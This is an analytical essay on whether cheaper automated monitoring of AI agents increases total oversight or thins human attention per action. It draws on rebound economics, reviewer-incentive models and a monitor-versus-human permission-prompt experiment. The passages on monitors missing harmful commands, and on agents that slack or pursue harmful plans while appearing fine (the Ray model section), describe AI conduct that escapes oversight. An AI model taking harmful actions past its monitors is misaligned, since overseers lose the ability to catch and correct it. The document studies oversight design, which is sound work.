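# Does cheaper AI oversight expand total oversight or thin it per deployment?

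## The question and the quantities it turns on

AI agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as running code, editing files and sending messages. Any of these actions can do damage, so organisations keep some oversight of their agents, meaning that a person or a program checks what an agent does and can stop it. At first people did most of this checking, often by approving actions one at a time, but software now does a growing share. An automated monitor, often itself an AI model, reads each action and passes it, blocks it or flags it for a person. A machine check costs far less than a human one, and an organisation can spend the saving on more checking or on running more agents with the same number of human reviewers.

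Suppose a software team runs ten coding agents (the numbers are invented). Each agent issues 300 commands a day, and the staff approve every one. This takes them ten hours a day in total, or 12 seconds per command. The company then installs an automated monitor that checks every command and passes one in a hundred to the staff for a decision, which is called escalation. A year later, the team runs two hundred agents. The staff has not grown and still spends ten hours a day on review, but now reviews only the escalated commands. Did oversight go up or down?

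### Four measures of the same team

Coverage, the share of actions checked by a human or machine, stayed at 100%. Human attention per action, total human review time divided by the number of actions, fell from 12 seconds to 0.6.

That 0.6 seconds is an average. Ninety-nine commands in a hundred get no human attention, and the hundredth gets a full minute, five times what it got before. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) defends this kind of concentration on the grounds that a code reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable module has less capacity left for the fragile one. So a falling average does not by itself mean worse oversight. The quality of oversight depends heavily on whether the monitor flags the right commands, because no human reviews a harmful command that it passes.

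The other two measures concern results. The catch rate is the share of harmful or mistaken actions that oversight stops or finds, and absolute misses are the number that get through in a given period. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides realistic values for the catch rate. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode replaces its permission prompts with an automated monitor. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a test environment and, once per session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

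Suppose that one command in a thousand is harmful, that the staff in the example do as well as those testers, and that they later refuse every harmful command the monitor flags. The team's two years then look like this:

| Quantity | Ten agents, human approval | Two hundred agents, monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Human attention per action | 12 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
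| Catch rate | 13.6% | 89% |
| Absolute misses per day | 2.6 | 6.6 |

The catch rate rose more than sixfold, and two and a half times as many harmful commands got through. The arithmetic behind the last row is

absolute misses = number of actions × share that are harmful × (1 − catch rate).

With these catch rates, the monitor lets through about an eighth of what the testers did, so the team has fewer misses than before until it runs about 78 agents. Misses can also rise without adding agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that models which work for long stretches have more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A better-behaved model would reduce misses by lowering the harmful share.

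A second identity links the single action to the whole:

total oversight = number of actions × oversight per action.

Oversight can be measured in any unit, as long as both sides use the same one. In the example, human review takes 3,000 × 12 = 36,000 seconds a day at the start and 60,000 × 0.6 = 36,000 seconds a day at the end, so the total is flat. If the company had doubled its review hours, the total would have risen to 72,000 seconds, while attention per action would still have fallen from 12 seconds to 1.2. The total rises whenever the number of actions grows by a larger factor than the oversight per action shrinks. Measured in machine checks, oversight rises from none to 60,000 a day in total and from none to one per action. People can therefore report that oversight has expanded or that it has thinned while describing the same team in the same week.

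### The case for each answer

The optimistic case begins with how people respond when an agent asks for permission. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. In those sessions, a monitor adds checks where there were almost none. In the experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after fifty or more prompts, while the monitor's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them after many harmless ones. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and testers in a sandbox, with no code of their own to lose, may well be less careful than working developers. Even so, the monitor stopped 800 commands that testers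 had approved, while testers stopped 6 that the monitor had approved, a gap wide enough to allow for considerable error.

Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, generalises the point to any organisation that can buy machine evaluation cheaply. A firm that used to sample 10% of its transactions could check them all. It could assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three, or examine work at intermediate stages as well as at the end. This would be a form of rebound, the extra use that follows when something becomes cheaper. Hill offers this as a hypothesis, without measurements, and attaches two conditions. The organisation must have wanted more checking than it could afford, and the costs that do not fall, such as setting the criteria and dealing with exceptions, must not be so large that the saving hardly matters.

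Hill also gives a reason to put less weight on the number of checks. He cites tests by Kohli in which nine leading AI models acting as judges supplied about as much information as two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A team that puts several monitors on every action may therefore raise its catch rate less than it expects.

The pessimistic case is that machine checks multiply, but so does the output that needs checking. Anthropic's announcement reports that, among its business customers, developers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, the packages of code changes that a colleague would normally review. Keener developers may simply have adopted auto mode first, but the increase would fit with some of the saving going into more output. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026)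 argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before any of that output is too difficult for an expert to follow. They cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who describes the last step in AI adoption as hundreds to thousands of agents running, most of them launched by Claude, while people "monitor by exception".

Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a marketing story about its customer Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, describes something similar. Rakuten's agents close issues roughly ten times faster than before, and the company keeps taking on more tasks. According to the story, "Adding more agents doesn't add judgment." It also claims that the number of tasks that truly need a person stays manageable, but gives no count.

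Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the human attention that remains also becomes less effective. People who only approve an agent's work gradually lose the skill and the knowledge of the situation that they need to spot a fault. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 as an irony of automation. If they are right, a reviewer who spends a minute on a flagged command is less likely to spot a fault in the second year than in the first. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, often in the middle of a plan that the user has to keep in mind. Their position paper relies partly on self-reports and on studies of other kinds of automation, so the size of the effect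 for agents is still uncertain.

An organisation does not have to do this. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than their overseers can follow. Its remedy is to cap each reviewer's load. When work exceeds the cap, the organisation slows its agents, pauses the less important ones or adds reviewers. Each of these options gives up part of the saving, which an organisation under competitive pressure may be unwilling to do.

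Whether people have more or less to review depends on the escalation rate as well as on growth in cases. Suppose a firm has 10,000 cases a month and staff read 1,000 of them. If a monitor reads all 10,000 and escalates 5%, staff have 500 to read. If it escalates 20%, they have 2,000, twice the old load, even with no growth in cases. Hill makes the same point without numbers and concludes that human review could increase or decrease.

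### Scalable oversight and the budget per action

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to keep human supervision effective as AI systems become more capable and more numerous, usually with help from AI. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Amodei and colleagues defined the problem in 2016 as how to make good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training AI. The emphasis later moved to supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, as Bowman and colleagues put it in 2022. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise describes the aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. One proposed method is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge. Another, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces to work from 2018, breaks a hard evaluation into simpler pieces that people can judge,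 then recombines them.

The older idea, that supervision is scarce and costs money, matters most for a team with two hundred agents. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has argued that it should be the central one. He describes an AI that takes so many actions that people don't have time to study them all closely, though a person could understand any one of them after long enough study. He thinks this case is more important for scalable oversight than the one people tend to picture, in which no human could ever understand the AI's actions. For example, if an agent submits a code change with a security hole in it, a reviewer could find the hole by spending a week going through the full record of the agent's work, but might miss it with only ten minutes.

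On this view, every organisation has a budget per action, whether or not anyone has written it down, and that budget determines how subtle a fault must be to go unnoticed. AI assistance is useful because it allows better oversight for the same human time, or equal oversight for less. The distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible" disappears when an action is so subtle that checking it would consume a whole project's funds. Shlegeris still expects the distinction to matter in practice, because he thinks much of the risk comes from early powerful systems that are not much smarter than people. A company that spent everything it had on examining one dangerous action by such a system would very probably see the danger, but it may miss it at the budget it can afford per action. Delay also matters, since a late review leaves an agent idle or comes after the damage.

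When a method improves the trade-off between human time and oversight quality, an organisation can use the gain in two ways. It can keep human time per action constant and catch subtler faults, or keep quality constant and spread the same hours over many more actions. Both count as success for the method, but only the first improves the oversight of each action. Under the second, the number of missed faults can rise in proportion to the number of actions.

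### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for describing this choice. The paper is about companies that use AI to do AI research, but the terms fit any fleet of agents. It defines oversight as the extent to which people understand a process and exercise informed control over it. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, staff hours and monitoring tools. The oversight gap is the difference between oversight demand and the oversight people actually achieve.

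Capacity is deliberately left out of that subtraction because an organisation can own good monitoring tools and leave them off, or have expert staff who spend the day on something else. Chan and colleagues mention cost and negligence as reasons capacity goes unused. They also note that automating routine work could give researchers more time for oversight, but that researchers might use the time to make AI more capable, which could raise the demand for oversight.

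For the team in the example, the monitor raised capacity and the extra 190 agents raised demand. Demand would have grown more slowly if the newer agents made fewer errors, and faster if the company had begun to trust them with more important decisions. Determining whether the gap widened requires knowing what the monitor and the staff stopped, not just that the monitor was bought.

### What different kinds of evidence can measure

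Economic theory and formal models can show when cheaper checking should lead to more checking per action and when it should lead to less, but not which of those conditions hold in a given company.

Experiments are the best source for catch rates because the experimenter plants the harmful actions and knows how many there were. Chan and colleagues class controlled tests of whether oversight systems catch sabotage as evidence of capacity, since a test does not show what happens in ordinary work. The experimenter also fixes the number of actions in advance, so experiments do not show how many agents a company would run once checks became cheap. To measure catch rates in ordinary work, Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into the real approval queue and counting how many the reviewers find under their normal load.

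Usage records have the opposite strengths. Software development logs show how many changes agents make, how many of those changes get reviewed, and sometimes how long the reviews take. These are the data needed to measure coverage and human attention per action. The logs seldom show harmful changes that nobody noticed. Company disclosures can add data about the monitor, such as how much it covers and how often it escalates, but the company decides what to publish, and there is rarely an outside count to compare it with.

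Older fields such as content moderation, computer security and medical screening have used cheap machine checks for longer. Some of them can also count their misses. A cancer that a screening programme overlooks often becomes apparent before the next appointment, whereas a bad line of code may go unnoticed for years. The comparison is weaker on volume, because cheaper oversight can increase the number of agents, while cheaper mammogram readings do not increase the number of women due for screening.

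## What the economics of rebound predicts

When oversight gets cheaper, the number of agents an organisation adds depends on its demand for their work. Economists have studied a similar question about fuel since 1865, when William Stanley Jevons asked whether more efficient steam engines would make Britain's coal last longer.

### Coal, rebound and backfire

In *The Coal Question*, Jevons argued that engines that burn less coal for the same work increase total coal use. They make steam power cheaper, so factories use more of it, and trades that could not afford it before begin to adopt it. The extra demand outweighs the saving on each engine. Jevons wrote that it was "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that economical use of fuel means using less of it. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014), a journal's introduction to a reprint of his chapter on fuel economy, includes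 this line and John Maynard Keynes's 1936 judgment that the argument about coal was "over-strained and exaggerated".

Economists now measure rebound as the percentage of an expected saving that extra use cancels. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should use 90. If its owner runs it more and it uses 91, the extra use has cancelled one of the ten kilowatt-hours the new model was expected to save, so the rebound is 10%. Jevons was claiming backfire, a rebound of more than 100%, in which the more efficient machine uses more energy than the old one did.

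In the 1980s the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes independently revived his claim, and in 1992 Harry Saunders named it the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate. It holds that if energy prices stay the same, any cost-effective gain in energy efficiency will raise energy use across the economy above what it would otherwise have been. In *The Rebound Effect*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Sorrell (2007) found flaws in the theory and evidence for the postulate and concluded that nobody had verified it, but he thought its defenders deserved a more serious hearing than they had received.

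### How much rebound researchers find

The best-measured part is direct rebound, the extra use of whatever became cheaper to run. Economists usually infer it from the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when its cost falls by 1%. (The elasticity is strictly negative, but only its size matters here.) If driving has a running-cost elasticity of 0.5, extra driving uses up half of the fuel that a slightly more efficient car should save. Gillingham and colleagues selected the studies with the most reliable methods, which covered petrol, driving and household electricity in rich countries. Most of the elasticities were between 0.05 and 0.40, which implies a direct rebound of 5% to 40%, and most of the studies were below 25%. Sorrell had earlier estimated direct rebound at under 30% for home heating, home cooling and car travel.

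Economy-wide rebound includes indirect effects. A driver who saves money on petrol may spend it on a flight. Lower demand for fuel also lowers its price, so other people buy more, and cheaper energy can speed up growth. Gillingham and colleagues did not expect the total to exceed 60% in most cases. They reached that figure by adding 30% for consumers' responses, 25% for falling energy prices and 5% for growth.

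Later estimates are higher. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 21 studies that simulate how a whole economy adjusts to an efficiency gain. The average rebound was 58% and the median 55%. Twelve studies that used other methods averaged 71%. In one of the twelve, Bruns and colleagues analysed American data from 1973 to 2016 and found a rebound of about 100% after four years, enough to cancel roughly the entire energy saving.

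Economists still dispute backfire because nobody can observe the economy that would have existed without the efficiency gains. Energy use and energy efficiency both rose over the last century, but economic growth could have raised energy use anyway. Researchers therefore rely on models, whose results depend on their assumptions. According to Gillingham and colleagues, consumers in Saunders's 1992 growth model treat energy-intensive goods as perfect substitutes for other goods, so backfire can occur by construction. If Saunders had assumed that production needs energy and other inputs in fixed proportions, the model would have produced no rebound.

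Two of the simulations that Brockway and colleagues reviewed modelled a 5% efficiency gain across all production sectors. The rebound was more than 130% for Scotland, so total energy use rose, but only about 30% for the United Kingdom as a whole, where energy use fell. The results differed because demand was more responsive to price in the Scottish case. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, where buyers take more when the price drops, while the UK exports little.

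Sorrell thought backfire most likely for general-purpose technologies that producers adopt at an early stage, such as steam engines in the nineteenth century and electric motors in the early twentieth. He thought it unlikely for technologies such as thermal insulation, which does one job and has little effect on growth. AI agents look more like the steam engine because firms use them in production, for many purposes, and began adopting them recently. But an automated monitor reduces only one part of an agent's cost, so its effect on the number of agents also depends on how large that part was.

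### When total human review rises

When the argument is applied to oversight, human review hours correspond to coal and agents' actions to the work engines do. Backfire then means that people spend more total hours on review after a machine takes over part of it. An energy planner would count backfire as a failure, but here it means that human oversight expands, if the measure is total hours.

Suppose review makes up a share *s* of the cost of an action, the price elasticity of demand for actions is ε, and review time per action falls by 1%.

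1. The cost of an action falls by *s*%, because review is only that share of the cost.
2. The organisation runs ε × *s*% more actions.
3. Total review hours equal the number of actions times the review time per action, so they change by about (ε × *s* − 1)%.

Total hours therefore rise only if ε × *s* is greater than 1. If review is three quarters of the cost, ε must exceed 1.33, but if review is only a tenth, ε must exceed 10, which would be extraordinarily high. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, hours cannot rise when ε is 1 or less.

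Human attention per action falls by 1% in every case, because that was the change we started with. Rebound can increase the number of actions and reviewers, but it cannot restore the lost time per action, however high the elasticity.

The product ε × *s* is also the direct rebound. If ε × *s* is 0.3, then 30% of the hours saved go to reviewing extra actions. This explains Sorrell's observation that direct rebound tends to be small where energy is a minor part of total costs. The energy studies imply a product between 0.05 and 0.40, far below the 1 needed for backfire.

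### A worked example

Real monitors cut review time by much more than 1%, so the rule for small changes is only a starting point. Suppose an organisation's agents take 10,000 actions a day, and each action needs 3 minutes of review by someone who earns $60 an hour. Review then costs $3 per action and takes staff 500 hours a day. Computing and other expenses add $1 per action, so each action costs $4, and review is 75% of that.

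The organisation then installs a monitor that costs $0.05 per action and sends 10% of actions to people, who still spend 3 minutes on each. Human review now averages $0.30 per action, and the total cost per action falls from $4 to $1.35. If ε is the same at every price, the number of actions grows by a factor of (4 ÷ 1.35)^ε.

Suppose also that one action in 1,000 is harmful and that the staff used to catch 80% of the harmful ones, missing two a day. The last column gives the catch rate the new arrangement needs to keep misses at two a day.

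| ε | Actions per day | Human review hours per day | Rebound in hours | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 50 | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 29,600 | 148 | 22% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 87,800 | 439 | 86% | 97.7% |
| 3 | 260,100 | 1,301 | 278% | 99.2% |

Human attention per action drops from 180 seconds to 18 in every row. Total hours return to their starting level if ε is about 2.1, and exceed it only if ε is higher.

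The break-even point is higher than the 1.33 that the rule gives for a small cut, because review's share of the cost falls from 75% to 22% as review gets cheaper. With ε at 2, and excluding the monitor's own cost, total review hours would rise from 500 to a peak of 667 as average review time fell from three minutes to one. Further cuts would then reduce the total. So automating review can at first increase an organisation's total human oversight and later reduce it.

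The required catch rates are high. At ε = 2, about 88 harmful actions occur each day instead of 10, and the organisation must catch all but two. If people have the final say on every flagged action, the overall catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags times the share of those that the reviewers refuse. Even if the monitor flagged every harmful action, reviewers who still refused only 80% of them would let about 18 through each day. The organisation would need more careful reviewers, or a monitor that blocks the worst actions itself.

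Two of the example's assumptions could easily be wrong. Flagged actions are probably harder than average. If each took 10 minutes to review instead of 3, the cost per action would be $2.05, and at ε = 2 total hours would rise to about 635. The $0.05 also leaves out the cost of building the monitor. Jevons made the same point about engines in a passage from his book excerpted in *Quotes, data and comments*. A better engine costs more to buy and maintain, so the buyer has to weigh capital against running costs. An organisation with only a few agents may never recover the cost of building a monitor.

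The example also holds the $1 of other costs fixed, while the cost of running AI models is falling. OpenAI cut the cost of serving one of its models by 20%, according to its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*. If other costs in the example halved to $0.50 after the monitor arrived, then at ε = 2 the number of actions would reach about 221,500 and human review would rise to 1,107 hours a day, more than double the original 500. Human review per action would stay at 18 seconds. The growth would come entirely from cheaper agents, so rising review hours at a company don't show that its monitor expanded human oversight.

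### How strongly demand for AI responds to price

No one has measured ε for agents' actions. The nearest evidence concerns tokens, the units of text AI companies charge for. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. They compared companies that sell the same model at different prices and used day-to-day price changes to estimate an elasticity just above 1. They concluded that a short-run Jevons effect across the market was unlikely, but cautioned that they could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price. Lisk (2026), also studying OpenRouter, estimated an average elasticity of about 0.78.

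Even if ε were 1, which is between these two estimates, total human hours in the example would fall by 70%. But the estimates do not transfer directly, because some of the response they capture is buyers switching between sellers, which adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes an extreme case. When OpenAI discounted two of its models in the summer of 2026, daily use rose 5.6-fold for one and 13.8-fold for the other, but most of the market share they gained came from rival labs. An organisation that moves its agents to a cheaper model may not be giving them more work.

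On the other hand, token elasticities can understate ε, because tokens are only part of what an action costs. Before the organisation in the example adds the monitor, computing and other expenses are a quarter of the total, so even if they were all tokens, a 1% fall in the token price would make an action only 0.25% cheaper. If the organisation responded by running 1% more actions, its ε would be 4. Token elasticities of around 1 are therefore compatible with backfire where human review is most of the cost. The estimates also cover short periods, and firms may need years to reorganise their work around agents. Usage records from software development show more directly how fast agent use has grown, but not how much of that growth cheaper oversight caused.

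Demirer and colleagues also report that the price of matching the model GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price buyers paid per token barely changed during 2025 because they moved to more capable models. An organisation could likewise put some of the savings from cheaper oversight into quality, by buying a better monitor or having people look longer at the actions it flags. Human time per action would then fall less than the technology allows.

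### Mandatory and discretionary review

The example assumes that people spend three minutes on every flagged action, however many there are. Whether they do depends on who controls the amount of review.

Under mandatory review, a flagged action cannot proceed until a person has given it the required time, so the supply of reviewer hours limits how far a cheaper monitor lets the fleet grow. At an average of 18 seconds per action, the 500 hours that used to cover 10,000 actions can cover 100,000. With ε at 2, the organisation wants to run about 87,800 actions and has hours to spare. With ε at 3, it wants to run 260,100, so it must hire more reviewers or leave agents waiting. The requirement sets a minimum for average human attention per action as long as the monitor keeps flagging a tenth of the actions.

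Under discretionary review, managers decide how many actions to escalate and how long to spend on them, and the agents keep working regardless. Attention per action can therefore fall without limit. Suppose the organisation sets its monitor to flag 1% of actions instead of 10%, which cuts the cost of an action from $1.35 to $1.08. At ε = 2, the number of actions rises by 56%, to about 137,200 a day, while human review falls from 439 hours a day to 69, an average of 1.8 seconds per action. If the organisation instead kept its 500 hours of daily review and let the fleet grow to ten million actions a day, the average would be 0.18 seconds.

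A rule that requires a person's approval but sets no minimum time works like discretionary review, because a hurried reviewer can approve in a second. Claude Code's permission prompts were of this kind. Reid and colleagues propose a cap on each reviewer's load, which works more like mandatory review because it ties the number of actions to the number of reviewers.

### Where the energy comparison fails

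Reviewing an action less may make it more dangerous, whereas a car that uses less fuel per mile still takes the driver just as far. Organisations want oversight for the harm it prevents, so total review hours are a poor measure of success, since 50 hours on the right actions could prevent more harm than 500 hours spread over all of them.

How much the organisation expands also depends on who pays for the harm. Suppose that each harmful action that gets through does $5,000 of damage. At the original 80% catch rate, this adds an average of $1 to every action, for a full cost of $5. If the monitor lowered the catch rate to 50%, the damage would add $2.50, and the full cost would fall only to $3.85. An organisation that paid for the damage would therefore have little reason to run many more agents. If its customers or the public bore the damage instead, its own cost per action would fall from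 $4 to $1.35, and it would expand more.

Similarly, Gillingham and colleagues regard energy rebound as a benefit unless it severely harms other people, since people who drive more or heat their homes better get something they value. Extra agents also produce something of value, but the harm from unreviewed actions is harder to predict than the pollution from a mile of driving, because it depends on what gets past the monitor.

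A monitor also makes agents more useful, as well as cheaper. Gillingham and colleagues cite a Mexican programme that helped households replace old appliances with efficient ones. Homes that replaced an air conditioner then used more electricity. They suggest that the new machines may have been better to use, for example because they were quieter, and that the programme's payments left households with more to spend. With a monitor, agents can work through the night because they no longer have to wait for a person before each step. For some organisations this will matter more than the $2.65 saved on each action, so agent use could grow by more than a price elasticity predicts.

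Finally, the supply of reviewers grows more slowly than the supply of fuel. Gillingham and colleagues expect oil producers to respond strongly to price in the long run. The backfire case in the example needs 1,301 hours of review a day, or about 163 people working eight-hour days, up from 63, and each of them must know the systems well enough to recognise a harmful action. Until the organisation has trained them, it can pay more for the few who are qualified, limit how many actions the agents take, or give each action less review time. Higher pay slows the growth in actions by making each one more expensive, and limiting the agents slows it directly. If the organisation gives each action less time, the fleet keeps growing, total review hours stay at what the existing staff can work, and attention per action falls in inverse proportion to the number of actions.

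## Models of how closely organisations choose to watch

The rebound calculation treated the review time for each flagged action as fixed, and total human hours rose only if ε × *s* was above 1. In practice, managers also decide how much to pay for vigilance, how many agents to run under one monitor and how much risk to accept, and reviewers decide how hard to look. Several models cover these choices. They are mostly theoretical, so they mainly help show which assumptions lead to thinner oversight.

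### Paying people to look for rare errors

In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon model a firm that pays a person to check an AI's work. The firm can't see how hard the person tries, so it pays for correct results. When the AI is nearly always right, someone who approves everything without looking earns nearly as much as someone who checks carefully.

A simplified version shows how fast the problem grows. Suppose that checking an action costs the reviewer $1 worth of effort and reveals any mistake, and that each uncaught mistake costs the firm $5,000. The AI makes a mistake with probability *p*, and the reviewer's only pay is a bonus *R* when the final result is correct. Checking raises the chance of the bonus from 1 − *p* to 1, which is worth *pR* to the reviewer, so the reviewer will check only if *R* is at least $1/*p*.

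| AI error rate | Bonus needed per action | Average loss prevented per action |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $250 |
| 2% | $50 | $100 |
| 1% | $100 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $5 |

The firm stops paying for review once the error rate drops below about 1.4%, even though the effort costs only $1 and prevents a much larger loss. A better AI can therefore let more mistakes through. At a 2% error rate the firm pays for review and catches every mistake, but at 1% it stops paying and ten mistakes per thousand actions get through. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of the research lists three options for a rational firm: limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

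Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend the result to other pay schemes. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, including accuracy on random spot checks, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. For more elaborate schemes based on accuracy, they prove only that the minimum payment to a risk-neutral reviewer grows with the logarithm of 1/*p*. That payment doubles when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, while 1/*p* grows a hundredfold. A well-designed contract might therefore slow the growth in payment considerably, but it can't stop it.

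These results depend on pay never going below zero. Otherwise the firm could offer a $1,000 bonus and charge the reviewer $999 for the chance to earn it. The results also assume that reviewers care only about money and effort, not professional pride.

Yin and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on the AI's error rate. The firm plants errors in a known share of the AI's tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. In the example, if 5% of actions contain planted errors worth $20 each, these earn the reviewer an average of $1 per check, whatever the AI's own error rate. Leaving aside the cost of planting the errors, review then pays for itself until the real error rate falls to 0.02%. Reid and colleagues recommended planted errors to measure reviewers, but the bonus also gives reviewers a reason to check. The method works only if reviewers can't recognise a planted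 error without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's real past mistakes.

An automated monitor can also help, because the bonus a reviewer needs depends on the error rate among the actions they see. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and a monitor flags 1% of all actions, including 89% of the harmful ones. About 9% of the flagged actions are then harmful, and the bonus needed falls from $1,000 for every action to about $11 for each flagged one. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from data on how people use AI predictions, finding that the best policy automates the cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones. Such a policy reduces human attention per action, but the firm can afford to pay for the attention that remains.

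### When the supervisor is software

Ray (2025), in *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents*, models a company that decides how many AI agents to run and how closely a supervisory AI watches them. The agents respond to rewards, much as contractors would. The company can't observe each agent's effort, only a noisy measure of the whole team's, and it bases the rewards on that. The variance of the noise is

*G*(*n*) × σ² ÷ *m*,

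where *n* is the number of agents, σ² is the underlying uncertainty and *m* is the amount of monitoring, which costs *k* per unit. *G*(*n*) grows faster than the team does, because large teams are harder to assess. Noise is expensive for the company because it makes rewards unpredictable, and the agents in the model demand compensation for that.

When monitoring gets cheaper, the company buys more of it and runs more agents. How much each increases depends on how quickly noise grows with team size. If *G*(*n*) is proportional to *n*² and the price of monitoring halves, Ray's formulas imply that the number of agents doubles and total monitoring quadruples. Monitoring per agent therefore doubles, while spending on it per agent stays the same.

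This is the clearest prediction of expansion among the models, since both total monitoring and monitoring per agent go up. But the noise in the team measure is unchanged, because the larger team is four times as hard to assess and gets four times the monitoring. The company is no better at noticing that one agent is slacking, and it now has twice as many agents that might slack. Judging oversight by the number of machine checks would suggest a large improvement, when the extra checks had only let the company run a larger team.

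Ray treats the agents' dislike of risk as a stand-in for a preference for safety, and finds that a stronger preference leads to smaller teams and less total monitoring. The formulas imply that the two shrink in proportion, so monitoring per agent doesn't change. So low total oversight can be a sign that a company is being careful about how many agents it runs.

This version of the model doesn't include people, so it can't be used to predict human attention. It also concerns how hard agents work, and an agent that works hard on a harmful plan would look fine.

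### When checking still needs people

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, assume that the checking that matters most has to be done by people. Someone who can judge one agent's output may be unable to keep up with a hundred agents running at once, simply for lack of hours. For each task, the model compares two costs:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
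- cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

The cost to automate keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow, but better computers don't automatically lower any part of the cost to verify. A programmer sees a compiler error within milliseconds, while an investor may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. Experienced people verify faster but charge more.

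In this model, the "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that agents can do more cheaply than workers, minus the share that people can verify within budget. If, out of 100 kinds of task, agents can cheaply do 30 and people can afford to verify 40, the gap is −10 percentage points. If agents can later do 80 while people can still verify only 40, the gap is 40 points, and agents can cheaply do at least 40 kinds of task that people can't afford to verify. Firms have a reason to use agents on those tasks anyway, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the harm.

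Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of verifiers to shrink. People learn to recognise bad work by doing junior work, which agents take over first. In the model, experience declines unless people keep practising, and simulated practice is the main substitute for real work.

The prediction that human coverage falls is partly true by definition. If a machine can perform a check, such as running a software test, the authors count that check as execution instead of verification. Their term "verification" covers only what machines can't yet measure, so it takes human time. Whether oversight thins in practice depends on how much of today's human checking is of that kind. Like Hill, the authors worry that AI systems share blind spots, but they accept that the cost to verify would fall with tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly. If such tools improved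 as fast as the agents did, the gap need not widen.

### Spending safety on more risk

An organisation may also respond to better protection by taking more risk, which is now known as risk compensation. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that better-protected drivers take more chances. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without the safety devices that the law had begun to require, but Peltzman estimated that riskier driving and other offsetting effects cancelled almost all of this benefit. Some of the data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians were dying.

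Later evidence counts against compensation on that scale. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that belted drivers became more dangerous to others. James Hedlund's review *Risky Business* (2000) suggests that people compensate only if they notice the safety measure, feel its effect, have a reason to change their behaviour and are free to do so. Few drivers want to drive faster because they are wearing a seat belt. But a company that installs a monitor so that it can run more agents meets all four conditions, so the seat-belt evidence may understate how much it will compensate.

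Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied a similar problem among AI companies in a 2022 working paper on the safety–performance trade-off. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, a post introducing an interactive version, describes a breakthrough that lets every company make many of its systems safer with little loss of performance. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy may be just as risky as before. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a closely related model in which companies split their spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. When a given level of safety costs less, a company can spend the saving on performance, and competition gives it a reason to do so.

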